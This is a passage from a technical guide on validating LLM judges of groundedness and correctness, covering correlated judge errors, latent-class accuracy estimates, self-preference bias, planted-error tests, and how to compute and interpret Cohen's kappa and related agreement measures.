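For nine judges with r = 0.391, this gives 9/4.13 = 2.2 votes. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

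Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right on 91–93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, the three together count as 1.4 independent votes. The error correlation between a leading model and a smaller open-weight one was only 0.07. A weaker second judge may thus add more independent evidence, but the open-weight judges were right on only about 66% of pairs, so many of their disagreements with the first judge will be their own mistakes.

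Repeated votes on the same pair also should not count as separate data points. When Hossain and colleagues treated ten votes on each of 100 pairs as 1,000 separate observations, they found a significant difference in up to 28% of comparisons where a test that counted each pair once did not.

Agreement among LLM judges is more informative when it can be compared with outside evidence. In *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) studied three human evaluations that other teams had each repeated twice, with conflicting results. In each case, panels of models agreed strongly with each other and with one of the two repeats. On meeting summaries, the panels' scores correlated at about 0.9 or higher with the original evaluation and one repeat, and close to zero with the other. The panels were used to help choose between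 existing human results, which is much easier than replacing them. For other uses, Huidrom and Belz say that a judge's reliability has to be shown separately for each task and domain.

### Estimating error rates from the verdicts alone

With three or more judges, there are statistical methods that appear to recover each judge's error rates without any labels. They are called latent-class methods because they treat the true status of each answer as a hidden (latent) variable. Dawid and Skene published the best-known one in 1979. A common way to run it has four steps:

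1. Take the majority verdict on each answer as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each judge's sensitivity and specificity against that guess.
3. Recalculate the probability that each answer is good, giving more weight to judges that now look more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Three judges giving yes-or-no verdicts can produce eight patterns, from three passes to three failures. The frequencies of these patterns add up to one, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the share of good answers, and the sensitivity and specificity of each judge. If the judges are better than chance and their errors are independent of one another, both among good answers and among bad ones, these seven frequencies are enough to find all seven unknowns.

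Latent-class estimates of judge accuracy depend heavily on the assumption that judges err independently. Suppose half the answers are good and three judges are each right 80% of the time, on good and bad answers alike. Judges 1 and 2 make exactly the same mistakes, and judge 3 errs independently. Judges 1 and 2 then always agree, and judge 3 agrees with them on 68% of answers. A latent-class method would estimate accuracy at 100% for judges 1 and 2 and 68% for judge 3. These estimates fit the verdicts perfectly, but they are 20 points too high for judges 1 and 2 and 12 points too low for judge 3.

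Real judges share only some of their mistakes, so the damage is usually smaller. On Kohli's main dataset, the Dawid-Skene method was right on 70.7% of items, slightly fewer than the 72.0% for a simple majority vote. It did slightly better than the vote on a second dataset (89.5% against 88.7%) and made almost no difference on two others. Language models share training data and methods, so their errors can depend on each other in any way, which is why Chen, Rambachan and Tamer derive ranges rather than single estimates. A team could use Dawid-Skene to decide which answers to read, but should not report its output as measured sensitivity and specificity.

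### Favouring its own or related models' answers

If the expense assistant runs on a model from the judge's family, the judge may score it too high. A simple test uses two model families, with one assistant and one judge from each. Both judges grade the same answers from both assistants. The scores below are invented.

| | Assistant A (family 1) | Assistant B (family 2) | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
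| Judge from family 1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | +0.10 |
| Judge from family 2 | 0.78 | 0.80 | −0.02 |

Each judge rates answers from the model related to it higher. Both judges graded the same answers, so a real difference in quality cannot by itself explain the 12-point gap between their comparisons. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes a similar protocol that records the model behind every system and judge, then counts how often judges favour systems built on their own model.

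The gap doesn't show which judge is closer to the truth, and it may arise because a judge that can't answer a question itself accepts wrong answers to it, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by comparing a judge's votes for its own answers with its votes for another model's. Only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, although these accounted for 89.6% of the total self-preference. Much of what looked like favouritism in individual cases may therefore have been poor judging.

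Some self-preference is also justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with verifiable answers and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but often because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference, where a judge prefers its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions the judge had trouble answering. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this harmful preference.

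Using a judge from another family doesn't fully solve the problem, because judges also favour models that merely resemble them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine judges on 39 models. Each model answered 8,707 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once as free text. The multiple-choice answers were used to measure each model's accuracy and how similar its mistakes were to the judge's. The judges then graded the free-text answers without a reference answer. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy.

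In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%, so the judge's scores put the two models in the wrong order.

Goel and colleagues note that they found a correlation but haven't shown that similarity causes the higher scores. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so the problem may grow as models improve. The two-judge test would miss this bias if both judges resembled the same assistant, because both would overrate it and the gap between the judges would disappear.

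### Planted errors

The checks so far compare verdicts with other verdicts. Planting errors gives the team answers whose status it already knows. It starts from text it has good reason to trust, such as reference answers or sentences copied from the policy, and makes one change to each:

- a changed number: "30 days" becomes "90 days"
- a reversed negation: "need approval" becomes "do not need approval"
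- a claim stronger than the source: "late claims may be refused" becomes "late claims will be refused".

The team mixes the texts containing planted errors with controls, which are copies of the original texts with only harmless changes of wording, and has the judge grade everything. The judge's catch rate is the share of planted errors it rejects, which is its specificity on errors of that kind. The share of controls it accepts is its sensitivity on such texts. The team needs both numbers because a judge that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate.

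Murugaraj and colleagues built test data in a similar way, by writing five versions of the answer to each question: ideal, partial, unclear, off-topic and hallucinated. Such sets are easy to make with a language model, but the model doesn't always introduce the error it was asked for. Changing 30 to 90 plainly makes the answer wrong, but it can be a matter of judgement whether a reworded sentence claims more than its source. In those cases, a person has to check the edit.

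### A study of overstated claims

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) reports a larger check of this kind. It tested whether seven judges in four domains notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. A language model edited sentences in seven ways that made a claim broader or more certain without changing any facts or numbers. It also made harmless edits to formatting, formality and word order.

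Three people then independently judged whether each edited sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed. On average, any two of them agreed on 85% of the items. They found that only 58% of the edits meant to turn a single observation into a general fact did so. Some edits meant to be harmless had added phrases such as "as is well known", which introduce a claim. The researchers kept only the edits that had the intended effect.

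Each judge gave a graded score, and the researchers set each judge's cut-off so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same under harmless edits. On average, 94.5% stayed the same. But the judges changed their verdict on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. The table gives the average for each kind of edit, with illustrations adapted to the expense example.

| Edit | Illustration | Verdicts that changed |
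|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | "some claims" → "all claims" | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring area | "travel claims" → "travel and training claims" | 44.5% |
| Dropped condition | "paid if you attach receipts" → "paid" | 37.9% |
| One observation stated as a general fact | "took a week in March" → "takes a week" | 35.8% |
| Wider group | "sales staff" → "staff" | 29.9% |
| Added intensifier | "faster" → "much faster" | 23.5% |
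| Removed hedge | "may be refused" → "will be refused" | 21.0% |

The judges detected 38.3% of the changes that made a claim cover more cases, but only 26.2% of those that made it more certain. All seven judges were better at detecting the first kind. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected the most changes (56%) and Llama 4 Scout the fewest (9%).

The study also shows that choosing a judge by its stability can be misleading. When asked to grade the same item again, Llama 4 Scout repeated its first grade 97% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 41%, even though Haiku detected the most.

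These results matter for groundedness because a judge should reject "Late claims will be refused" when the source policy says only that they may be. If the judge misses such changes, an assistant that routinely overstates its sources can get a high groundedness score, and a new version that keeps the sources' hedges will hardly score better. A team that cares about this should include overstated claims in its planted set and tell the judge explicitly how to treat them.

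The figures may not apply in other settings, because the judges were mostly small or low-cost models, the claims were scientific, and the task was to detect overreach, which is narrower than groundedness. The edits didn't change facts or numbers, so the study doesn't show how often a judge would miss a wrong deadline.

### Why the catch rate may not hold for natural errors

A catch rate measures how many of the team's planted errors a judge finds, but the assistant's own errors may be of different kinds. Suppose a judge catches 95% of changed numbers and 40% of overstated claims. On a planted set with equal numbers of each, it catches 67.5%. If nine in ten of the assistant's real errors are overstatements and the rest are changed numbers, it catches about 46% of the real errors. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* similarly notes that the sentences that survived its filters are not a sample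 of what a judge scores in use.

Errors of the same kind can differ in how hard they are to catch. A planted "90 days" is arbitrary, whereas an assistant is more likely to say "60 days", because that was the old rule. Natural errors are plausible by a language model's standards, which would make them harder to catch for a judge that is also a language model. Some of an assistant's real failures, though, are so blatant that any judge would notice them. A low catch rate on a kind of error that the assistant is known to make is a good reason to change the judge. A high catch rate shows that the judge can catch such errors when they are planted, but it does not estimate the judge's specificity on the test set.

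### Answers that a fixed rule can verify

The last check does use the assistant's natural errors. A short program can mark the answers to some questions, such as those that ask for a number, a date, a name or a choice from a list. For the expense question, the program might accept any answer that contains "30 days" and no other number of days. The team runs the judge on the same answers and compares the two sets of verdicts. If the program is reliable, the comparison gives the judge's sensitivity and specificity on these questions, as a human-agreement study would. Fiedler's legal questions allowed this comparison because each had a known correct option.

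Rules can be wrong too. This one would reject "you have a month after you get back" and accept "30 days from the day you book". Reading the cases where the rule and the judge disagree, usually a short list, will reveal many such errors. It will miss the cases where both are wrong, so a judge that also accepts the second answer would be marked correct.

The larger limitation is that this check covers only questions a rule can mark. These tend to have short, definite answers, which are probably also the easiest for a judge. A judge that is right on 97% of questions about deadlines and amounts may do much worse on "What should I do if I lost my receipt?", where a good answer has several parts and can take many forms. If the test set contains both kinds of question, the team can report the judge's error rates only for the first kind.

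Rules can do less for groundedness. A program can check that every number, date and quotation in an answer appears in the retrieved passages, which would catch an invented "90 days". But it would accept "claims above $500 do not need approval" even if the passage says they do, because "$500" appears in the passage.

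## Cohen's kappa: how to compute it and how to read it

A fixed rule can check deadlines and amounts, but only people can check the judge on open-ended questions and on most questions of groundedness. Once people have graded some answers, a two-by-two table like the one for the 200 invented answers can compare their grades with the judge's. Researchers usually reduce that table to a single number, Cohen's kappa, which is simple to calculate but easy to misread. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960.

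### The formula

The obvious summary is raw agreement, the share of answers on which the judge and the person give the same grade. It can be high for uninteresting reasons. If 95% of answers are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with a careful grader 95% of the time. Kappa therefore sets raw agreement against the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own rate of marking answers correct but assigned the marks at random. The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

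*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) has a real table to work through. The study tested models on questions about South Korean fire-safety law, with the National Fire Agency's official replies as reference answers. GPT-4o judged each answer correct or incorrect. To check its judgments, two authors graded GPT-4o's own answers by hand. The table's figures are percentages of all answers checked.

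| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| **Total** | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100 |

1. Raw agreement is 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3%, so pₒ = 0.883.
2. The judge marks 62.1% of answers correct and the people mark 72.0% correct. By chance, both would say "correct" on 0.621 × 0.720 = 0.447 of answers and both would say "incorrect" on 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.106. Together these give pₑ = 0.553.
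3. Kappa is (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) = 0.74.

The earlier table of 200 invented answers has almost the same raw agreement, 87%, but its kappa is only 0.62. More of its answers are good (80%), so chance agreement is higher (0.66), and a similar raw agreement gives a lower kappa.

### Kappa does not show which way the judge errs

In the statute-law table, the judge's score is 62.1% and the people's is 72.0%. The kappa of 0.74 doesn't show that the judge's score is ten points too low. The second and third rows below are invented to show how little kappa depends on this gap. They keep the agreements the same and change only whether the judge or the people passed the disputed answers.

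| Passed by judge only | Passed by people only | Judge's score | People's score | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 10.8% | 62.1% | 72.0% | 0.738 |
| 5.9% | 5.8% | 67.1% | 67.0% | 0.735 |
| 10.8% | 0.9% | 72.0% | 62.1% | 0.738 |

A judge that is ten points too strict and one that is ten points too lenient get the same kappa. The judge whose score is almost exactly right gets a slightly lower kappa, because chance agreement falls a little when two raters mark answers correct at different rates.

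The full table is therefore more useful than the kappa calculated from it. Here it shows that in nearly all the disagreements, the judge rejected a good answer. Chae and colleagues read examples and found that this happened mostly when the official reply was short. The judge treated the reply as the complete standard and marked down answers that were more specific. The kappa alone would not have revealed this fault, which a team might fix by changing the prompt.

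### The effect of prevalence

Kappa also depends on prevalence, the share of answers that are good. The table below is for one judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, on test sets that differ only in prevalence.

| Share of answers that are good | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
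| 95% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.14 |

As good answers become more common, both raters label most answers "correct", so their chance agreement rises and they can exceed it by less. The same happens when nearly all answers are bad, because both raters label most of them "incorrect".

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, but the low values are informative. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers are good, and the judge rejects 95 of the good ones and 45 of the 50 bad ones. About two thirds of its rejections are then mistakes. If half the answers were good and the judge had the same error rates, nine in ten of its rejections would be right. Kappa is lower on the first test set because the judge's rejections are less reliable there.

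Comparing kappas across test sets can be misleading. If a team improved its assistant from 50% to 95% correct, the judge's kappa would fall from 0.80 to 0.43, and the team might wrongly conclude that the judge had broken. Groundedness scores are especially prone to this problem. If 95% of claims are supported, the moderate judge from the earlier examples (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7) would have a kappa of only 0.34.

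In extreme cases kappa is unusable. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, a health-care study, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 observations per item. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, yet Fleiss' kappa, a version for several raters, was 0.027. On five other items every rating was identical. Chance agreement is then 1, so the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined.

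### Weighted kappa for graded scales

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally. On a 0–2 groundedness scale, a judge that gives 1 where a person gives 2 loses as much as one that gives 0. Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, makes larger disagreements cost more:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ·oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ·eᵢⱼ).

Here oᵢⱼ is the share of answers that the judge grades i and the person grades j, and eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, which is the judge's rate of giving i times the person's rate of giving j. The penalty wᵢⱼ is 0 when the grades match. On a 0–2 scale, linear weights are |i − j|/2 and quadratic weights are (i − j)²/4. If every disagreement has a penalty of 1, the formula gives ordinary kappa.

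Suppose a judge and a person grade 100 answers for groundedness (invented figures):

| | Person: 0 | Person: 1 | Person: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: 0** | 15 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| **Judge: 1** | 4 | 17 | 9 | 30 |
| **Judge: 2** | 1 | 9 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total** | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 72 answers, differ by one grade on 26 and by two grades on 2. By chance they would differ by one grade on 42 and by two on 20.

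| Weighting | Penalty for one grade | Penalty for two grades | Observed penalty | Chance penalty | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Quadratic | 0.25 | 1 | 0.085 | 0.305 | 0.72 |

The same grades give three different kappas depending on the weighting, so a report has to state which weighting it uses, and the team should choose it before seeing the results. Linear weights suit a report that averages the grades, because being off by one grade changes an answer's score half as much as being off by two.

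If the report instead gives the share of answers above a cut-off, the team should apply the cut-off first and then calculate an ordinary kappa. If only answers graded 2 count as grounded in the table above, both raters pass 40 answers, both fail 40, and they disagree on 20, which gives a kappa of 0.60. Reporting the quadratic kappa of 0.72 would overstate the support for that pass rate.

### The verbal bands

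Many papers describe kappa values in words using a scale that the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* describes a stricter scale that Mary McHugh proposed later. The boundaries below are rounded.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.20 | slight | none |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | fair | minimal |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | moderate | weak |
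| 0.60 to 0.80 | substantial | moderate |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | almost perfect | strong |
| above 0.90 | almost perfect | almost perfect |

The statute-law judge's kappa of 0.74 is "substantial" on one scale and "moderate" on the other. No experiment or theory fixes the boundaries between these labels. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* points out that Landis and Koch called them arbitrary. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, notes that the thresholds are not universally accepted.

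McHugh argued that calling 61% agreement "substantial" is misleading in a clinical laboratory, where a 40% error rate would be serious. As reported, this argument mistakes kappa for percentage agreement. When half the answers are good, a kappa of 0.61 corresponds to raw agreement of about 80%. But the underlying point is sound, because how much disagreement is tolerable depends on what the grades are for, and a fixed scale doesn't account for that.

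The labels also don't account for prevalence, which moved the judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity from the top of "substantial" down to "slight". Kappa also depends on the number of grades. If two raters are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors spread evenly over equally common grades, their kappa is 0.49 with two grades, 0.60 with three and 0.66 with five, even though their accuracy is the same.

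### Sampling error

A kappa from a small sample is imprecise. An approximate 95% interval is

κ ± 1.96·√(pₒ(1 − pₒ)/n) / (1 − pₑ),

where n is the number of answers that both the judge and the person graded.

*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to sort a model's failures into three types: incoherent text, failure to retrieve the needed information, and "other". One author sorted 50 of the failures without seeing the judge's labels and matched the judge on 39. With pₒ = 0.78 and pₑ = 0.40, kappa is 0.633, which the paper places in the "substantial" band. The paper reports no confidence interval, but the formula gives 0.44 to 0.82, a range that extends from the "moderate" band to "almost perfect". A more exact large-sample formula gives a slightly narrower interval, 0.46 to 0.81.

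The paper also reports a kappa of 0.851 after excluding every item that either rater labelled "other". This figure is relevant because the paper's main argument depends on the distinction between the two remaining types. But the exclusion removes 10 of the 50 items, including 8 of the 11 disagreements, so the figure measures agreement only on items that neither rater labelled "other". The kappa for all three types should come first, as it does here.

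The statute-law table gives percentages but not the number of answers, which a reader needs to work out the interval around 0.74. That interval would be about ±0.14 with 100 answers and about ±0.05 with 800.

The formula assumes that the graded items are independent, but claims from the same answer are not. A bootstrap accounts for this by resampling whole answers instead of individual claims. The team draws answers at random from its sample, with replacement, until it has as many as it started with, then recalculates kappa. It repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. The number of answers to grade depends on how precise the estimate must be.

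### Comparing the judge with a second person

Comparing a judge's kappa with the kappa between two people grading the same answers is more useful than comparing it with the bands. If careful graders reach only 0.62 with each other, a judge at 0.60 is doing about as well as a person would, but if they reach 0.88, the same judge is doing worse.

In Chae and colleagues' study, kappa was 0.88 between the two human raters and 0.74 between the judge and people. The task was evidently clear enough for people to rate consistently, so ambiguous questions can't account for most of the judge's disagreements. In *FACTUM*, by contrast, the judge agreed with the two assessors almost as well as they agreed with each other.

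The human–human and judge–human kappas should come from the same answers, because prevalence affects both. If half the answers in a pilot were bad, its human–human kappa doesn't show what a judge should reach on a test set where 5% are bad. The judge–human kappa should also use one person's grades, as the human–human kappa does. A majority verdict usually contains fewer mistakes than one person's grades, so a judge will tend to agree better with the majority than with any one person. Comparing a judge–majority kappa with a kappa between two people therefore makes the judge look better relative to people than it is.

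A judge can agree with human graders more often than they agree with each other, although some researchers treat human–human agreement as a ceiling. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) hypothesizes that it approximates an upper bound on classifier performance. Suppose half the answers are good, two people each grade 90% of answers correctly, and all errors are independent. The two people agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers, for a kappa of 0.64. A judge that never erred would agree with either of them 90% of the time, for a kappa of 0.80, and one that was right 95% of the time would reach 0.72. Both kappas exceed 0.64 because the judge makes fewer errors than the person it replaces in the comparison.

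Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed the same effect by simulation. They trained a simple model on labels from two artificial annotators who labelled items partly at random. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, but the model agreed with them at about 0.35 because it always chose the more likely label, which averaged out their noise. The paper also cites an earlier review that found 20 real systems doing better than human agreement. A model can lose this advantage if it lacks information the annotators use. An LLM judge that hasn't learned from these particular graders may also lack the advantage, but in principle it could still exceed their agreement.

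A judge that exceeds human–human agreement isn't necessarily better than the human graders. It may share one grader's habits, or the graders may have had unclear instructions. Low human–human agreement is mainly a reason to review the disputed answers and the grading guide before blaming or praising the judge.

### Other measures of agreement

Several other statistics summarize the same table. The table below gives their values for the statute-law data, for the judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity, and for a judge that passes every answer.

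| Measure | Statute-law table | 90/90 judge, 50% good | 90/90 judge, 95% good | Passes everything, 95% good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.42 | −0.03 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Youden's J | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

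Raw agreement is the easiest measure to understand and belongs in every report because it shows how many verdicts were disputed. It is a poor basis for choosing a judge when most answers are good, because the judge in the last column would score highest.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For two raters giving yes-or-no grades, it is nearly the same as Cohen's kappa, except that it pools both raters' grades to calculate chance agreement. Alpha also works with any number of raters, skipped answers, and graded scales. If five experts each grade an overlapping part of the sample, alpha can use all their grades, while Cohen's kappa can only compare two experts at a time on the answers they both graded.

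Gwet's coefficient, called AC1 for plain categories and AC2 for graded ones, defines chance agreement differently from kappa. With yes-or-no grades, if π is the average share of answers the two raters marked correct, chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), which shrinks as the grades become more lopsided. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) recommend AC2 in *LLM-as-a-Judge* because kappa and alpha can look deceptively low when one grade dominates. Gwet's coefficient is therefore useful for checking whether people apply a grading guide consistently when nearly all the answers deserve the same grade.

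Gwet's coefficient is a dangerous choice for validating a judge. In the last column it is 0.95 for a judge that catches no errors, while kappa and J are both 0. Its stability on lopsided samples keeps a good judge's score from being misleadingly low, but it also keeps a useless judge's score high. A team that reports the coefficient on such a sample should report the judge's specificity next to it.

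The choice of measure also matters on graded scales. Pradhan and colleagues compared several judges' scores with human scores for how relevant legal passages were to a query, on a scale from 1 to 4. For GPT-4o, raw agreement was 0.56, kappa 0.35, alpha 0.70, and AC2 0.63 with linear weights or 0.78 with quadratic ones. Much of the difference between these figures presumably comes from near misses, which unweighted kappa counts as full disagreements. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could describe the same judge as fair or as excellent.

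Their data also show why correlation does not measure agreement. Llama 2 70B gave the same grade as people only 26% of the time, compared with 40% for Claude 3 Opus, yet Llama's rank correlation with people was higher (0.68 versus 0.64). A judge can put passages in roughly the right order while grading them all too high or too low. James also warns that two raters can be perfectly correlated and still consistently differ.

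When the human grades can be treated as the truth, Youden's J is the better measure of a judge's ability. Collot and colleagues argue that kappa and alpha are unsuitable here because they treat the raters as equals and measure how consistent they are, whereas someone choosing a judge wants to know how often it is right about good answers and about bad ones. J depends only on those two rates, so it stays at 0.80 for the 90/90 judge whatever the prevalence. At a prevalence of 50%, kappa equals J. Balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2, also extends to graded scales, by averaging the share of answers the judge gets right within each grade.

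J also has drawbacks. If 95% of 200 graded answers are good, only 10 are bad, and one changed verdict among those 10 moves J by 0.10. Like kappa, J doesn't show the direction of error: a sensitivity of 0.95 with a specificity of 0.75 gives the same J as the reverse. If the human graders often make mistakes, J will usually understate the judge's accuracy, and it is more informative to compare the kappa between people with the kappa between judge and person. Collot and colleagues recommend looking at the underlying table whichever statistic a team uses, and a report that prints the table's four counts lets readers calculate any of these measures.

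### What a good kappa supports

If a team finds a kappa of 0.74 with a narrow interval, close to the kappa between its own graders, it can reasonably say that the judge agrees with the graders far more than chance would explain. It can also use the judge's verdicts to look for topics where the assistant does badly. But it can't present the judge score as the assistant's accuracy, since the statute-law judge had the same kappa and its score was ten points off. The size of such an error depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which the team can estimate from the same graded sample and use to correct the score.

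The finding also applies only to the answers that people graded. Chae and colleagues checked the judge on GPT-4o's answers but also used it to score four other models, and its error rates may differ on those. A team comparing two assistants should calculate the judge's error rates separately for each, because one kappa for the pooled answers can hide a difference between them.

A change to the judge model, the prompt, or the cut-off that turns grades into passes calls for a new check, even if the provider describes a new model version as an improvement. A kappa for correctness gives no information about the same judge's groundedness verdicts, since those come from a different prompt and different evidence. The report should therefore name the model version and print the prompt along with the kappa.

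Kappa also can't reveal a mistake that all the raters share. James distinguishes reliability, which is consistency between raters, from validity, which is whether they are measuring the right thing. If the reference answer for the expense question still said "60 days", the judge and two conscientious graders would all mark "60 days" correct and "30 days" wrong. Kappa on such questions would be 1 even though every verdict was wrong.

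## How closely judges have matched people on groundedness and correctness

Teams that have not run their own human-agreement study often cite someone else's, and the best-known is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). It reported that strong LLM judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. But the judges and people in that study were choosing the better of two chatbot replies, which a person can do without checking whether either is correct or supported by a source. The figure is therefore weak evidence about groundedness or correctness. Later studies measured agreement on those two properties directly, and their results range from almost no agreement to as much as people reach with each other.

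### Groundedness in the TREC 2024 support study

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained human assessors on 45 submissions and 36 questions. TREC is a long-running series of evaluations organised by NIST, the US standards agency. For the 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, teams submitted systems that answered open-ended questions taken from web search logs and cited a passage for each sentence where they could. The assessor and GPT-4o each read a sentence and the first passage it cited, then rated the passage's support for the sentence as full, partial or none.

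On 22 of the questions, the assessors worked from scratch and produced 6,742 labels. GPT-4o's label matched theirs exactly 56% of the time. On the other 14 questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it, and exact matches rose to 72%. The higher figure isn't an independent measurement, because seeing GPT-4o's label can influence the assessors' choices.

The from-scratch labels differed in a consistent direction.

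| Label | Assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% |

These shares imply a chance agreement of 0.34 and therefore a kappa of about 0.33. If full support scores 1 and partial support scores 0.5, as in the study's metrics, the assessors' labels average 0.53 and GPT-4o's average 0.64, which is 0.11 higher.

Most of the gap comes from unsupported sentences. When the assessors chose "no support", GPT-4o agreed only 40% of the time, and when it disagreed it usually chose "partial support". Thakur and colleagues found that it sometimes chose "partial support" for a passage that shared the sentence's theme but supported none of its content. A comparable case would be "You have 30 days to file a travel claim", with a citation to the page about approving claims above $500. GPT-4o also overlooked details at the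 ends of sentences.

GPT-4o had a sensitivity of about 75% and a specificity of about 73% when only full support counts as grounded and the assessors' labels are treated as correct.

The judge did much better at ranking the submissions. Kendall's tau, the rank correlation between its scores and the assessors', was above 0.79 in every comparison, so the judge and the assessors put roughly nine in ten pairs of submissions in the same order. Part of that agreement comes from counting citations, because one of the two metrics gives every uncited sentence a zero, whoever the judge is. On single answers, the two sets of scores often differed widely.

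### Two readings of the re-check

Thakur and colleagues then asked another person to label from scratch 537 sentence–passage pairs, drawn at random from those on which GPT-4o and the assessor had disagreed. When the assessor had not seen GPT-4o's labels, this person matched GPT-4o on 51% of pairs and the assessor on 31%, and chose the remaining label for the other 18%. When the assessor had seen them, this person matched GPT-4o on 52% and the assessor on 37%.

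Many of the disagreements may have been human mistakes, in which case the 56% match understates how good the judge is. The examples give this some support. Assessors missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes seem to have relied on what they already knew about the topic. If the third reader would also have accepted every label on which the judge and the assessor agreed, the judge would be right on about 78% of the from-scratch labels (56% plus 51% of the remaining 44%), and the assessors on about 70%.

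On a more sceptical reading, the re-check doesn't validate the judge, because it left out every pair on which the judge and the assessor agreed. Both could have been wrong on many of those, so 78% is a best case. The third reader was also just one person, and a lenient one, who marked half of the disputed pairs as full support. A lenient reader tends to agree with the more lenient grader, whichever is right. A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o even more often, but this adds little because models share mistakes.

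The sceptical reading seems stronger about the judge's accuracy, though the re-check casts real doubt on the assessors' labels. GPT-4o's average was 11 points too high if the assessors were right, but if the third reader was right, the error was smaller and the average might even have been too low. A second set of human labels on a random sample, including cases where GPT-4o and the assessors agreed, would have been more informative.

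*FACTUM* reports much higher agreement on groundedness, with a kappa of 0.68 between its Llama judge and people. A team looking for a groundedness figure to cite could therefore find two careful studies, one with a figure twice as high as the other's.

### Correctness with a reference answer

The most favourable large result for correctness comes from Han and colleagues. Four models answered questions from six datasets, which included reading comprehension, technical support and corporate documents, sometimes with retrieved passages. Three experts each graded all 1,994 answers against a reference as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the average kappa between two experts was 0.801.

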